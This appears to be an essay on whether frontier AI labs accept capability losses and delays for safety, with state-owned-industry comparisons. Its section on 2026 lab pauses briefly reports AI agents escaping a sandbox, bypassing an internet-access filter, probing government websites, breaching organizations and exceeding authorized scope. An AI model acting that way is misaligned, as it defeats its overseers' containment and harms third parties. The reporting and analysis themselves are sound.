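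In cybersecurity, the loss is much greater. The filters consistently blocked Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Claude Opus 4.8 did the work instead, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 was no better than the older model at these tasks. The public version therefore lacks much of the ability of Mythos 5.1, which wrote working attacks on a version of the Firefox browser in 98% of trials. Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, did so in 52%.

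When a safety measure diverts questions to another model, a lab can reduce the loss of capability by choosing a better substitute. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that Fable 5 sent a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 usually sends them to Opus 5 instead. On one set of biology problems that human experts could not solve, Opus 5 scored 51.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 44.1%, so the switch might even help. But on a test of analyzing gene activity in tissue, Mythos 5.1 led by 77.6% to 72.5%.

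Switching models also has a small safety drawback. In Anthropic's tests, the substitute sometimes behaved slightly worse than Fable 5.1 would have, although it was also less able to help with anything dangerous.

### Withheld features in GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general version will review code for security problems and repair them but refuses to write a program that proves a weakness can be exploited, so most customers can't buy this ability even though the model has it.

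OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also loses sales in defensive cybersecurity, which Fortune (2026) reports the company sees as a critical source of revenue. It initially gave full access to a small group that included the US government and organizations protecting critical infrastructure, and planned to add more customers later, so some of those sales may only be delayed. No published figure shows how large the loss is. OpenAI would also have faced legal and political trouble if criminals had used the full version.

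The restrictions have not kept either company from the top of general rankings. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ranked Astra and Fable 5.1 joint first on its index in September, with a score of 53 each. The company tested Fable 5.1 with its substitute model in use. Astra cost only about 40% as much per task as Fable 5.1, a much larger difference than the 23.7% of extra computing that the 2025 filters required. Both leading models were restricted, which is evidence against the strong claim that a lab can't give up any capability and stay at the frontier. It is weaker evidence about a lab that is alone in restricting its model, because both leaders had similar restrictions.

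### The cost of a six-week delay

Filters add a fairly steady running cost, while a delay gives rivals time to catch up or move ahead. One way to measure that loss is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI, the research organization that maintains the index, estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. During a six-week delay, the frontier would therefore move by

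15 × 6/52 ≈ 1.7 points.

Epoch AI also gives a slightly lower estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, six weeks of progress would be 1.6 points. A six-week delay is realistic, since Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least that long.

The table shows several labs' best scores as of early August 2026, before Astra and Fable 5.1 came out. The last column converts each lab's distance behind Anthropic into time, at 15 points a year.

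| Lab | Best model | Score | Months behind Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.8 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 6.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 6.9 |

If Anthropic alone had been six weeks behind its actual schedule, it would have been about 1 point behind OpenAI instead of 0.8 points ahead. It would still have been more than 3 points ahead of Moonshot, a Chinese lab. A lab could therefore lose first place because of a short delay but remain at the frontier.

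Customers might not notice a difference of 1.7 points. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the score. Customers also choose models for particular jobs, and two models with the same overall score can differ greatly at writing code or reading legal documents.

Progress also comes in jumps, so how much a delay hurts a lab depends on when its rivals release their models. Between August 2025 and June 2026, a new model took first place on the index about every six weeks on average. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for only 23 days before OpenAI overtook it in December 2025. If Google had released it six weeks later, it would never have led. A six-week delay to Fable 5 would have hurt Anthropic less, because no model in Epoch AI's data through early August beat it. Anthropic couldn't have known this in advance, which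 is one reason a lab might overestimate how much a delay would hurt it.

The financial loss could be larger than the change in the index suggests. If Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth of 45% depended entirely on new models and every model arrived six weeks late, its revenue at any later date would be lower by

1 − 1/1.45^(6/13) ≈ 16%

for as long as it kept growing at that rate. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a lab can keep finding customers for its existing models. But even a quarter of this loss would be serious for a company with tens of billions of dollars in sales.

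The effect also depends on what the lab delays. If it holds back a finished model but keeps training the next one, it loses six weeks of sales and may then return to its original schedule. If it stops training, all its later models may be late too. A lab that develops models 10% more slowly falls further behind each year, trailing by 1.5 points after one year and 3 points after two. The gap could grow faster if the lab uses its newest models to help build the next ones.

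The measured penalties don't include the capability a lab loses by never trying some training methods, such as those that would make a model's reasoning unreadable. They also come from fairly modest safety measures. The 12-month delay in Gan's model would lower a lab's score by 15 points if its rivals did not slow down. That would have put Anthropic at 147.5 in the table, more than 6 points below xAI.

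## What labs did when safety was costly, 2025–2026

A leading lab could probably delay its work by six weeks and stay at the frontier, but competition might still keep it from choosing to. In 2025 and 2026, the leading labs made their written safety promises depend more on what rivals did. But OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their own work several times in the second half of 2026, usually after something went wrong.

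### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI said it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without such safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the rival's release had changed the risk, and admit publicly that it was relaxing its rules. It would also have to judge that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that safeguards on one model protect people less when someone can get the same dangerous help from another.

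Google DeepMind gave a similar reason in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some protections benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on what the others did.

These clauses probably deter nobody, because a careless lab loses little if OpenAI loosens its safeguards. They look a little like the threat in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back because its rival will race if it doesn't, but that threat works because a firm that provoked it would lose a lot. The clauses mainly let the least careful frontier lab pull the others' standards down toward its own.

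Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", arguing that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the rest of the industry moves ahead quickly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

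Kaplan's argument goes further than the formal models do. In Gan's model of three labs, one lab that almost stops its research still cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, though a common rule cuts it much more.

Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept the pledge while its value rose from about $4 billion to $183 billion, and dropped it in the month that it raised money at a $380 billion valuation, but concedes that the dates don't show that one caused the other. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had to give up little to keep the pledge in 2023, when its models were far less dangerous, and would have had to give up more as they improved.

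Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Its senior leaders, its board and an independent trust can veto large advances in capability. Anthropic also lists separately what it will do alone and what it thinks every lab should have to do. The difference between the lists roughly shows how much safety the company considers necessary but won't promise alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and thinks Anthropic should at least try to follow the rules it wants for everyone.

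Anthropic had already softened a smaller promise. In 2023, it committed to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time any of its models needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did say which capabilities would require ASL-4.

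### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on October 26, 2026. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so Anthropic had good reason to admit costs that it might leave out of its publicity. For the same reason, companies tend to list every risk, including remote ones.

Anthropic wrote that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that accept fewer limits (quoted in Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*). According to the same article, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and the company has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. If its models stopped improving, its revenue could fall quickly, but it would still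 owe this money.

thezvi, who reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, also concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In the same document, Anthropic warns that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News.

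A month later, Amodei described full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, as "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). His statement is consistent with the prospectus if Anthropic means to keep people in the loop. But human involvement slows the loop, and the company has told investors that its future depends on the loop working.

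Anthropic's managers are unusually free to accept a loss. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and the independent trust can elect most of the board. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. That is bad for shareholders who want to hold the founders to account, but it also means investors can't easily replace managers who slow down.

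Restraint at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that companies whose shareholders have more power would also show restraint. A failure by Anthropic to slow down would be stronger evidence that other labs would fail too, since few are better placed to slow down.

### OpenAI's pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. The company said that more capable models are riskier to develop and test internally, and that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet the necessary standards.

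The pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from outside systems. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began after OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the attack on July 20, it lasted less than six weeks. OpenAI kept working on products during the hold and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after restarting the run.

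OpenAI stopped again later that month. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces this pause to an agent in training that got past a filter on its internet access on September 20 and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

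This pause was broader than the one in August because it also covered testing and using the models, at least when they could operate tools such as a web browser. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It could still work on less capable models in the meantime.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Businesses wouldn't want an agent like that in their systems, so OpenAI might have held it back even if it had cared only about sales. The company apparently hadn't given up on a successor, since thezvi was looking forward to a "6.2 Astra" soon after Anthropic filed its prospectus.

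### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had similar trouble that summer. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practices) for several weeks. Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1.

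On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No accident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company had decided these models required better alignment and security than it had at the time.

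Anthropic delayed training its latest model mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

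Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, Freedom Bunker reports. It delayed full internal use of one advanced model to do more testing and improve its monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Research and development continued on a smaller scale. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, together at least 2% of its roughly 5,300 employees.

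Anthropic's AI development had become much faster before the company announced this delay. METR estimated in early November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. METR also thought that development could accelerate further by default. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic removed a lot of the supporting detail from the published report. McCandlish said this was partly to protect trade secrets and partly to avoid showing others how to go faster.

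If Anthropic kept up the doubled speed for a year but made no progress for six weeks of it, it would still make about 1.8 times (2 × 46/52) as much progress as in a year at the old speed. The delay matters in a close race, but it only partly offsets the company's acceleration.

### What rivals did

There is little sign that other labs slowed because OpenAI did. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta, which it described as speeding up. Eight days before OpenAI's announcement, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model anyone can download, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged lower barriers for such models in the United States (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*).

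In September, Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, but he also said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Anthropic's summer pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but Anthropic had its own break-ins to deal with.

Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. It also reports that Google ranks first on an index of coding agents with Gemini 4 Neon, the last of the four. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

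None of these releases can be a response to Anthropic's delay, which became public only on November 30. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one lab's restraint makes its rivals more careful only if they know about it and believe it. A better test of whether the delay has this effect will be what Google, Meta and OpenAI do between December and the end of the delay. So far, the clearest case of a rival copying Anthropic is OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators, which is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run.

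How long Anthropic can delay also depends on how far behind its competitors are. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months. Epoch AI, cited by Yeni Safak, estimates that freely downloadable models, some of the best of which are Chinese, trail closed ones by only about four months, and six weeks is more than a third of that. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that Chinese labs have begun to fall behind because OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy through distillation. If he is right, American labs can delay longer than they could a year ago without losing their lead.

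### Revenue, market share and share prices

The available figures show no obvious penalty for pausing. OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $40 billion in mid-August and close to $70 billion by the end of September, though the second figure comes from unnamed sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Bloomberg reported at the end of September, after both pauses, that the company was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

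Over the summer, Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% to 45%, and its estimated value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, according to Yeni Safak. But its stock market listing on November 19 raised $81 billion, the most of any listing on record. The shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, WPXI reports.

This does not show that pausing attracts customers or investors. Revenue responds slowly because customers mostly buy models that a lab trained months ago. OpenAI's September revenue depended largely on work it had done before the pauses. If Anthropic's next model begins pretraining in January, any sales the company loses to the delay will be lost later in 2027, when the model would otherwise have been on the market.

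Many other things changed at the same time. OpenAI cut prices by 80% in July and released Astra in September, when Anthropic also cut the price of its Opus models by 20%. thezvi mentions customers' concerns about how Fable stores their data, and claims that demand is usually weak in the third quarter. Since both labs paused some work in the same months, comparing them also can't show how either would have done if it alone had slowed down.

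A lab's market share depends on whether one counts traffic or spending. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models handled 13% of the text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of developers' spending there, according to Yeni Safak. A lab could therefore lose a lot of traffic to cheaper rivals and keep the customers who pay the most. Neither measure shows what effect a pause would have.

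The rise in Anthropic's share price is just as hard to interpret. The company announced the training delay together with its hold on releases, its staff changes and Amodei's proposals for a law. The 15.9% rise also includes any general movement in technology shares that day. Some investors may have thought that better security made an expensive accident less likely. Others may have noticed Amodei's warning that AI able to build its own successor could arrive soon, which suggests a very powerful product. Six weeks of extra safety work alone is unlikely to have made the company about a sixth more valuable.

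### Who benefited from the restraint

The externality argument implies that a lab will do too little to protect other people, though it may still protect itself. Only a sacrifice that a lab makes mainly for others would directly contradict the argument.

| Restraint | What came before it | What the lab gained for itself |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Agents escaped their limits | Less risk of further break-ins, lawsuits and strict new rules |
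| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | It avoided selling an unreliable agent |
| Anthropic's paused training environments | Break-ins during misconfigured tests | Less risk of further break-ins, lawsuits and strict new rules |
| Anthropic's delayed pretraining | No incident, according to Amodei | Better protection against theft of its next model |

After a break-in, a lab has strong financial reasons to find out what went wrong, especially because insurance may not cover the damage. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole industry, could cover, according to CBS News. A lab without that coverage has to bear the loss itself, at least up to the value of the company.

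OpenAI's pauses are therefore consistent with the argument about externalities. They are harder to reconcile with the strong claim that competition prevents a lab from accepting any loss of capability, since OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run for weeks while its rivals carried on.

Anthropic's six-week delay comes closest to a sacrifice for others, because no accident or law required it and no rival had promised to do the same. But Anthropic also benefited. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, UA.News reports, and a thief who copied its next model would get its most valuable product for nothing.

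Concern for the company's own survival could justify the rest. A delay that lowers a company's value by 1% is worth it if it cuts the chance of losing the whole company by 1 percentage point. RogerDearnaley writes that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% to 25%. For someone who believes the risk is 20%, the delay has to remove only a twentieth of it, compared with a fifth for someone who believes it is 5%. A lab whose leaders think the danger is great may therefore slow down when a less worried lab wouldn't, even if both act only in their owners' interest.

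RogerDearnaley also explains why a lab with such beliefs might delay but not stop. Because of the "saviour premium" described earlier, a lab that trusts itself more than its rivals doesn't want to leave the race to them. A short delay lets it be more careful and stay in the race without handing over the lead. This reasoning works only if the lab really is more careful than its rivals. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, but Anthropic's written policy no longer requires this.

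Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". He gave examples in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, which thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. They include strict filtering of biology questions, delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, the dispute with the Pentagon, and giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

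Anthropic's biology filters burden the company but mainly benefit others. They annoy paying customers, and most of the people they protect from biological weapons will never buy anything from Anthropic. The company does get some protection from lawsuits and bad publicity. thezvi agrees that the choices on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations, some not visible to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of them.

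Calvin, by contrast, had listed ways Anthropic behaves like any other lab in the AI race. It has deals for $500 billion of computing power, has a team designing its own chips, and spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. The list also included the dropped pause pledge and a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the summer's break-ins on misconfigured tests, a claim it later backed away from.

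Both lists can be accurate. Most of the sacrifices Amodei names come from limiting who may use a model and for what, and a lab can make them while developing the next model at full speed. Calvin's list is mostly about how fast labs develop models. This roughly matches the weak claim, which predicts that a lab will make some sacrifices for safety, but fewer than society would want, and will be most reluctant to fall behind. The November delay is an exception because it postponed the next model.

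### Whether the announcements are sincere

Skeptics think labs talk about safety to win favorable laws or a better reputation. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Albergotti, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, 2025). Others accuse the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by warning how powerful they are. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) repeated this charge in June, when Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown only days after it filed confidentially to sell shares.

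The six-week delay drew similar criticism. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules aimed at labs with large legal teams would let those labs shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post was suspicious because the delay will end around when the new Congress meets. Another, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now have spent its time and computing power on the later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic would have given up little by delaying.

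When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says these companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. thezvi worries that candidates may name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about what matters to recruits. If Amodei is right, though, a lab that visibly gives something up for safety makes up for part of the loss by attracting talented staff.

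Some of the replies are about sincerity. Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for years, thinks that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, believes that Anthropic's staff are sincere too, but he thinks they deserve more criticism for it, because the company makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. People can be sincerely worried about AI and still race to build it, so Amodei's sincerity wouldn't prove that his company has slowed the race.

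A fake delay would be risky for Anthropic. Many employees would know the company was still pretraining its next model, and one commenter expects that somebody would expose it. Another thinks Anthropic would be sacrificing trust for very little gain, unless the race were within months of its end. A real delay is also an expensive way to lobby, since Google can use the time to take Anthropic's customers whether or not Congress passes a law.

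This doesn't answer Archimedes, because Anthropic could be telling the truth about pretraining while using its chips for other profitable work. An outside evaluator such as METR could check. METR has already seen scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers, and with similar access it could compare how the company used its computing power before and during the delay. If most of the computing power during the delay went to improving models that Anthropic was about to sell, the delay set the company back much less than six weeks.

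## How state-owned industries have handled safety

There are too few state-owned AI developers to show whether a government would accept losses that private labs refuse. But governments have for decades run water utilities, coal mines, reactors and rockets, where the owner can spend money or time to protect people who have no share in the business. Their record is mixed, and it suggests that removing competition doesn't remove every reason to cut corners.

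### Public and private facilities under the same law

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) provides the most direct comparison, between publicly and privately owned American facilities that do the same job under the same environmental laws. Its Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and its Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. The study controlled for past violations, the state, the year, some features of each facility, and poverty and income in the surrounding county.

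| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules in a given year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious, often persistent air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
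| Any sanction for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules in an average year, and public ownership raised the chance of a violation by roughly 1 percentage point. When the researchers included many other kinds of polluters, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

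Konisky and Teodoro think failures to test and report are the best guide to managers' conduct, because a utility can break a health limit simply because it draws its water from a dirty river. These failures are also the closest parallel to AI, where a regulator would depend heavily on a developer's own tests and incident reports.

They attribute the gap to managers' different incentives. A private company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise water rates or taxes. Penalties also hurt public bodies less. The people the regulator is trying to protect end up paying a city water department's fines, and no regulator can realistically close a city's only water supply.

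Public bodies also have political allies in government. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then got an exemption through legislation. Konisky and Teodoro quote two political scientists, Wilson and Rachal, who concluded in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible."

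If that is right, state ownership could weaken binding rules on AI. A fine on a nationalized lab would mostly move money from one government account to another. A regulator would need the power to stop the lab's work, and the lab's allies in government might resist that.

Public water utilities broke the rules more often than private ones, even though water utilities are usually local monopolies and face little competition. A single state owner of every American lab might therefore still skimp on safety, because its managers would have to fight for their budgets.

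Konisky warned against drawing simple conclusions from the study, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). One reason for caution is that public hospitals and utilities often serve places that private companies don't want to, and county income figures may not fully capture how hard those places are to serve.

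### State-owned companies on the stock market

*Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, by Hsu, Liang and Matos, examined publicly listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017 and found that state-owned companies responded more to environmental issues than other companies did. The effect was larger where the domestic government held a bigger stake, and in countries that lacked energy security and strong environmental regulation. The paper found a similar effect on social issues but none on the quality of corporate governance.

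State-owned companies might simply be in industries that get more attention from environmentalists. In a 2017 version of the study, Hsu and colleagues therefore compared how state-owned companies and others changed after the Copenhagen Accord, the 2009 international climate agreement. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between the two groups, and it showed that the state-owned companies improved more.

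The same version attributes the effect to stakes that domestic governments held directly, not to those held by sovereign wealth funds or foreign states. Among the 2026 proposals, Altman's public fund would have been a passive investor, which makes it more like a sovereign wealth fund than a direct government stake. Senator Sanders's fund is harder to classify because it would have had half the votes.

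The two studies may disagree partly because regulation was stronger in one setting than in the other. Where rules are weak, a private company has little reason to protect outsiders, but a government can order a company it owns to do so. Where rules are strong, private companies fear the regulator, while public bodies can sometimes ignore it. American AI law is still closer to weak than strong, which is a point in favor of state ownership for now. Differences in what the studies measured could also explain the disagreement. A listed company with private shareholders is very different from a city water department, and engaging with environmental issues isn't the same as avoiding violations.

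Research within China suggests that which officials are in control also matters. *Government's green grip* reports that companies controlled by the most central or most local levels of government had significantly weaker environmental performance than those controlled by the levels in between. Liang and Langbein found lower sulfur dioxide emissions where state-owned firms were more dominant, but the effect was significant only in provinces with few corruption investigations. This is hard to interpret, since few investigations could mean either that officials are honest or that corruption goes uninvestigated.

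### Chinese coal mines

Unlike most air and water violations, coal mining accidents can kill people immediately, and China's mines were for a long time the deadliest in the world. About 6,000 miners died each year in the 1990s, or five for every million tons of coal, according to The Conversation's *Turkey mine disaster*. By 2005 the official rate was 2.73 per million tons, still almost 70 times the American rate of 0.04 given in the Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry*.

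In China, large state mines looked much safer than small ones. In official figures for the early 2000s, the death rate per ton was several times higher at township and village mines than at large state mines. According to a U.S. Congress hearing record (2005), the Chinese government had some control over safety standards in large state-owned mines but virtually none in small private ones, where most fatal accidents happened.

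Much of this difference probably comes from size and equipment. A large mine can afford machinery and proper ventilation, whoever owns it. Township mines also had close ties to local governments, so they were not a clear example of private ownership. State mines had terrible accidents too. An explosion at the Sunjiawan mine in Liaoning in February 2005 killed at least 209 miners, according to CECC's *Another Major Coal Mine Disaster Adds to China's Mine Death Toll* (2005). Human Rights Watch's *Take Tough Action to End China's Mining Tragedies* (2005) notes that the disaster, "like many others", happened at a state-owned enterprise.

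A better test would keep the owner the same and change who supervises the mine. *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) does this with China's key state mines. The central government handed management of these mines to the provinces in March 1998 and took back safety supervision in February 2001. Using data from 1995 to 2005, the paper compares provinces' death rates in these mines during the three years of local control with the rates before and after.

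In their model, a mine can use a safe method or a cheaper, dangerous one, and needs to bribe local officials to use the dangerous one. Let p be the chance that it causes an accident, m the chance that the authorities find out and punish those responsible, and f the fine. The mine uses the dangerous method if the extra profit, after bribes, is at least

m × p × f.

Suppose the chance of an accident is 10%, the chance of detection is 20% and the fine is 50 million yuan. The expected fine is then 1 million yuan, so a dangerous method that adds 3 million yuan in profit is worth using. If local newspapers raise the chance of detection to 80%, the expected fine becomes 4 million yuan and the mine does better with the safe method. The officials similarly weigh bribes and extra tax revenue against the chance of losing their careers.

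Death rates rose sharply while the provinces were in charge. During those years, the rates were about twice as high where the vice governor responsible for safety was a native of the province, and Jia and Nie take this as a sign that collusion was easier there. Provinces that published more newspapers per person had lower death rates.

The handover happened everywhere at once, soon after the Asian financial crisis, so something else could have caused the national rise. The difference between native and outside officials is harder to explain away, because both groups worked through the same crisis. Jia and Nie also checked that the government hadn't been sending natives to provinces that were already more dangerous.

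In this model, the central government can't see which method a mine uses. It would have much the same problem if it owned an AI lab and the officials supervising the lab could win promotion through fast progress, even if nobody bribed them.

In *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, Wright (2021) concludes that the official figures since 2003 almost certainly reflect a real and remarkable improvement in Chinese mine safety. Economic development, labor market changes and a healthier industry all contributed, but he considers the state's commitment and policies central to how fast and how far deaths fell. Previously, local officials who enforced safety rules lost economic gains and got little political reward.

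Rewarding officials for safety can lead them to compete on it. Shi and Xi, in *Race to Safety*, found that coal mine deaths in a Chinese city tended to rise and fall with deaths in politically neighboring cities, an effect that stopped at provincial borders. They attribute this to the central evaluation of officials, which leads neighbors to match one another's effort. An official whose neighbors are careless therefore has less reason to be careful. This resembles Amodei's "race to the top", except that a superior sets the reward. A government that owned several labs could in principle make them compete on safety, if it could measure AI safety as easily as it counts mining deaths.

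### American reactors that changed hands

One often-cited study of ownership and nuclear safety is about how profit affects safety once a reactor's owner begins to earn market prices. After the United States deregulated many of its electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Most of the sellers were private companies whose prices the state regulated, so the sales weren't a test of public ownership.

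*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't. It found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had expected the new owners to neglect it. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell, though Hausman describes the estimates as noisy. The sold reactors also generated more electricity.

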